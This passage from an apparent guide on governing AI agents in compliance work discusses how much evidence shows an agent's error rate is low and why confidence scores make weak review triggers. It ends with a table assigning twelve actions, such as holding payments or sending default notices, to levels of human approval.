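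The company may not need an error rate as low as 0.1%. In the example with the notice of default, review is no longer worth its cost when the error rate falls below about 0.33%, and roughly 900 cases without an error would be enough to show that the rate is below that level.

These numbers assume that somebody would have noticed every error. If the evidence comes from reviewers who catch only 60% of errors, the company needs about 5,000 cases without a detected error, not 3,000, to show an error rate below 0.1%. The cases must also be independent and resemble future ones. If the company sends 3,000 correct notices from an accurate database in one week, it learns little about what the agent does when a certificate is missing.

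When the company changes the model, the count of cases starts again, because a different system handled the earlier ones. IMDA notes that a model update or a change in autonomy may require a full governance review, while a small change to the instructions may need only a light one. But even a small change can affect the error rate, and McKinsey reports that agents in use often need adjusting every couple of days. A company that sends 1,000 notices of default a year would need three years to collect 3,000 cases, and it will probably have replaced the model by then.

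The evidence is therefore easiest to collect for frequent actions such as reminders, where the company needs it least. The company may never collect enough evidence on rare and serious actions, so a person should keep approving them. Running each new model on old cases with known answers provides evidence faster, but it tests only for mistakes the company already knows about.

The company can also widen an agent's autonomy in stages. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began introducing AI coding agents in October 2025. It first limited them to its own employees and lower-risk systems, without connections to additional tools. After building central monitoring and other controls, it began extending access to other agencies and adding approved tools. IMDA's account of the project gives no required error rate, so the example shows more about limiting possible damage than about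 proving reliability.

The invented company could start by letting its agent send notices without approval only under small contracts, and check a random sample of them. It should also decide in advance when to require approval for every notice again, for example after two confirmed false notices in a month. Otherwise, managers used to the savings may find a reason to let the agent continue without approval.

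### Why confidence is a weak trigger

Some systems ask the model how confident it is and send only the doubtful cases to a person. This takes little effort, but it fails in the supplier example because the agent has no information about the unread email and so no basis for reporting doubt.

A company that uses confidence scores has to compare them with actual results. Suppose 20 of 1,000 notices are wrong, and the model gives 15 of those a score above the threshold. If people review only the notices that score below the threshold, they can catch at most five of the 20 errors.

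A score that looks like a confidence level may measure something else. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a Canadian agent that scores texts from 0 to 1 and starts a correction process when the score is 0.80 or below. The score is the model's estimate of how well a text complies with the law, not of how sure the model is. The model can be sure that a text is only half compliant and score it 0.5, or be sure of a score of 0.95 and be wrong.

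The agent classified all 15 test texts correctly. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault calculate that its true accuracy could still be as low as 80%, which agrees with the error rate of about 20% that the formula 3/*n* allows. The texts were also easy to tell apart. Most of the bad ones openly rejected the law or announced coercive measures, while the good ones were uniformly positive. The bad texts scored 0.05 or less and the good ones at least 0.90, so a threshold of 0.30 would have worked just as well. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that the test can't show how the agent would handle a borderline text.

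When a text fails, the model rewrites it up to three times and refers it to a reviewer only if the recorded scores stay at 0.80 or below. The same model therefore edits the text, grades it and determines whether a person has to review it. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault did not evaluate this process. During development, the provider withdrew the model they were using, and they switched to another by changing one setting. A company could do the same in minutes, but it would then have to measure the error rate again.

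Facts that ordinary software can check make better triggers. The gate could hold a notice if two records disagree, if the agent hasn't searched the inbox, or if the supplier has written since the alert. A low confidence score can justify adding a case to the reviewer's queue, but a high one shouldn't remove a case that a fixed rule put there.

What the agent asks the reviewer also matters. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 test scenarios, distinguishes between asking for permission, which the reviewer can give with a quick yes, and asking for a missing fact, which the reviewer has to look up. Some scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. A company could build similar pairs from its own cases to test whether its agent becomes more cautious when it can't undo an action.

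### Twelve compliance actions

The table applies the criteria to twelve actions. "Act, then review" means a person checks all or a sample of the actions soon afterwards. "Never delegate" means a person reaches the decision from the evidence, although an agent may collect documents and draft the text.

These assignments are starting points, and the law may require stricter ones. Closing alerts is the most debatable because the consequences of missing a crime are so uncertain. A bank should let an agent close alerts alone only in narrow groups where the bank has tested the agent on known suspicious cases.

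| Action | Assignment | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect records for a case | Act alone | Reading changes nothing for the customer, if the agent can open only what the case requires |
| Close an exact duplicate of an open alert | Act alone | Ordinary software can confirm the match, and the original alert stays open |
| Ask a supplier for its current certificate | Act alone | A mistake costs the supplier one email, and a daily limit contains repeated errors |
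| Rank alerts by urgency | Act, then review | An alert with too low a rank can wait for weeks, so staff should check some from the bottom of the list |
| Close a low-risk alert as harmless | Act, then review | Nobody outside will report a wrong closure, so staff need random and targeted samples |
| Hold one payment because of suspected fraud | Act, then review | The money could be gone before a person reads the case; the customer needs a review within hours |
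| Hold a payment because of a possible sanctions match | Act, then review | The payment may be illegal, but a person must quickly check whether two people share a name |
| Mark a supplier as in default | Approve first | The entry can trigger notices and lower the supplier's rating in other systems |
| Send a notice of default | Approve first | A false notice can cause large losses, and a correct one can wait an afternoon |
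| Report a data breach to the regulator | Approve first | The 72-hour deadline leaves time for a person to check the report |
| File a suspicious activity report | Never delegate | The customer can't see or contest the report, and the bank can't fully take it back |
| Close a customer's account or end a supplier's contract | Never delegate | The harm is large and hard to undo, and such cases are too rare to prove an agent reliable |
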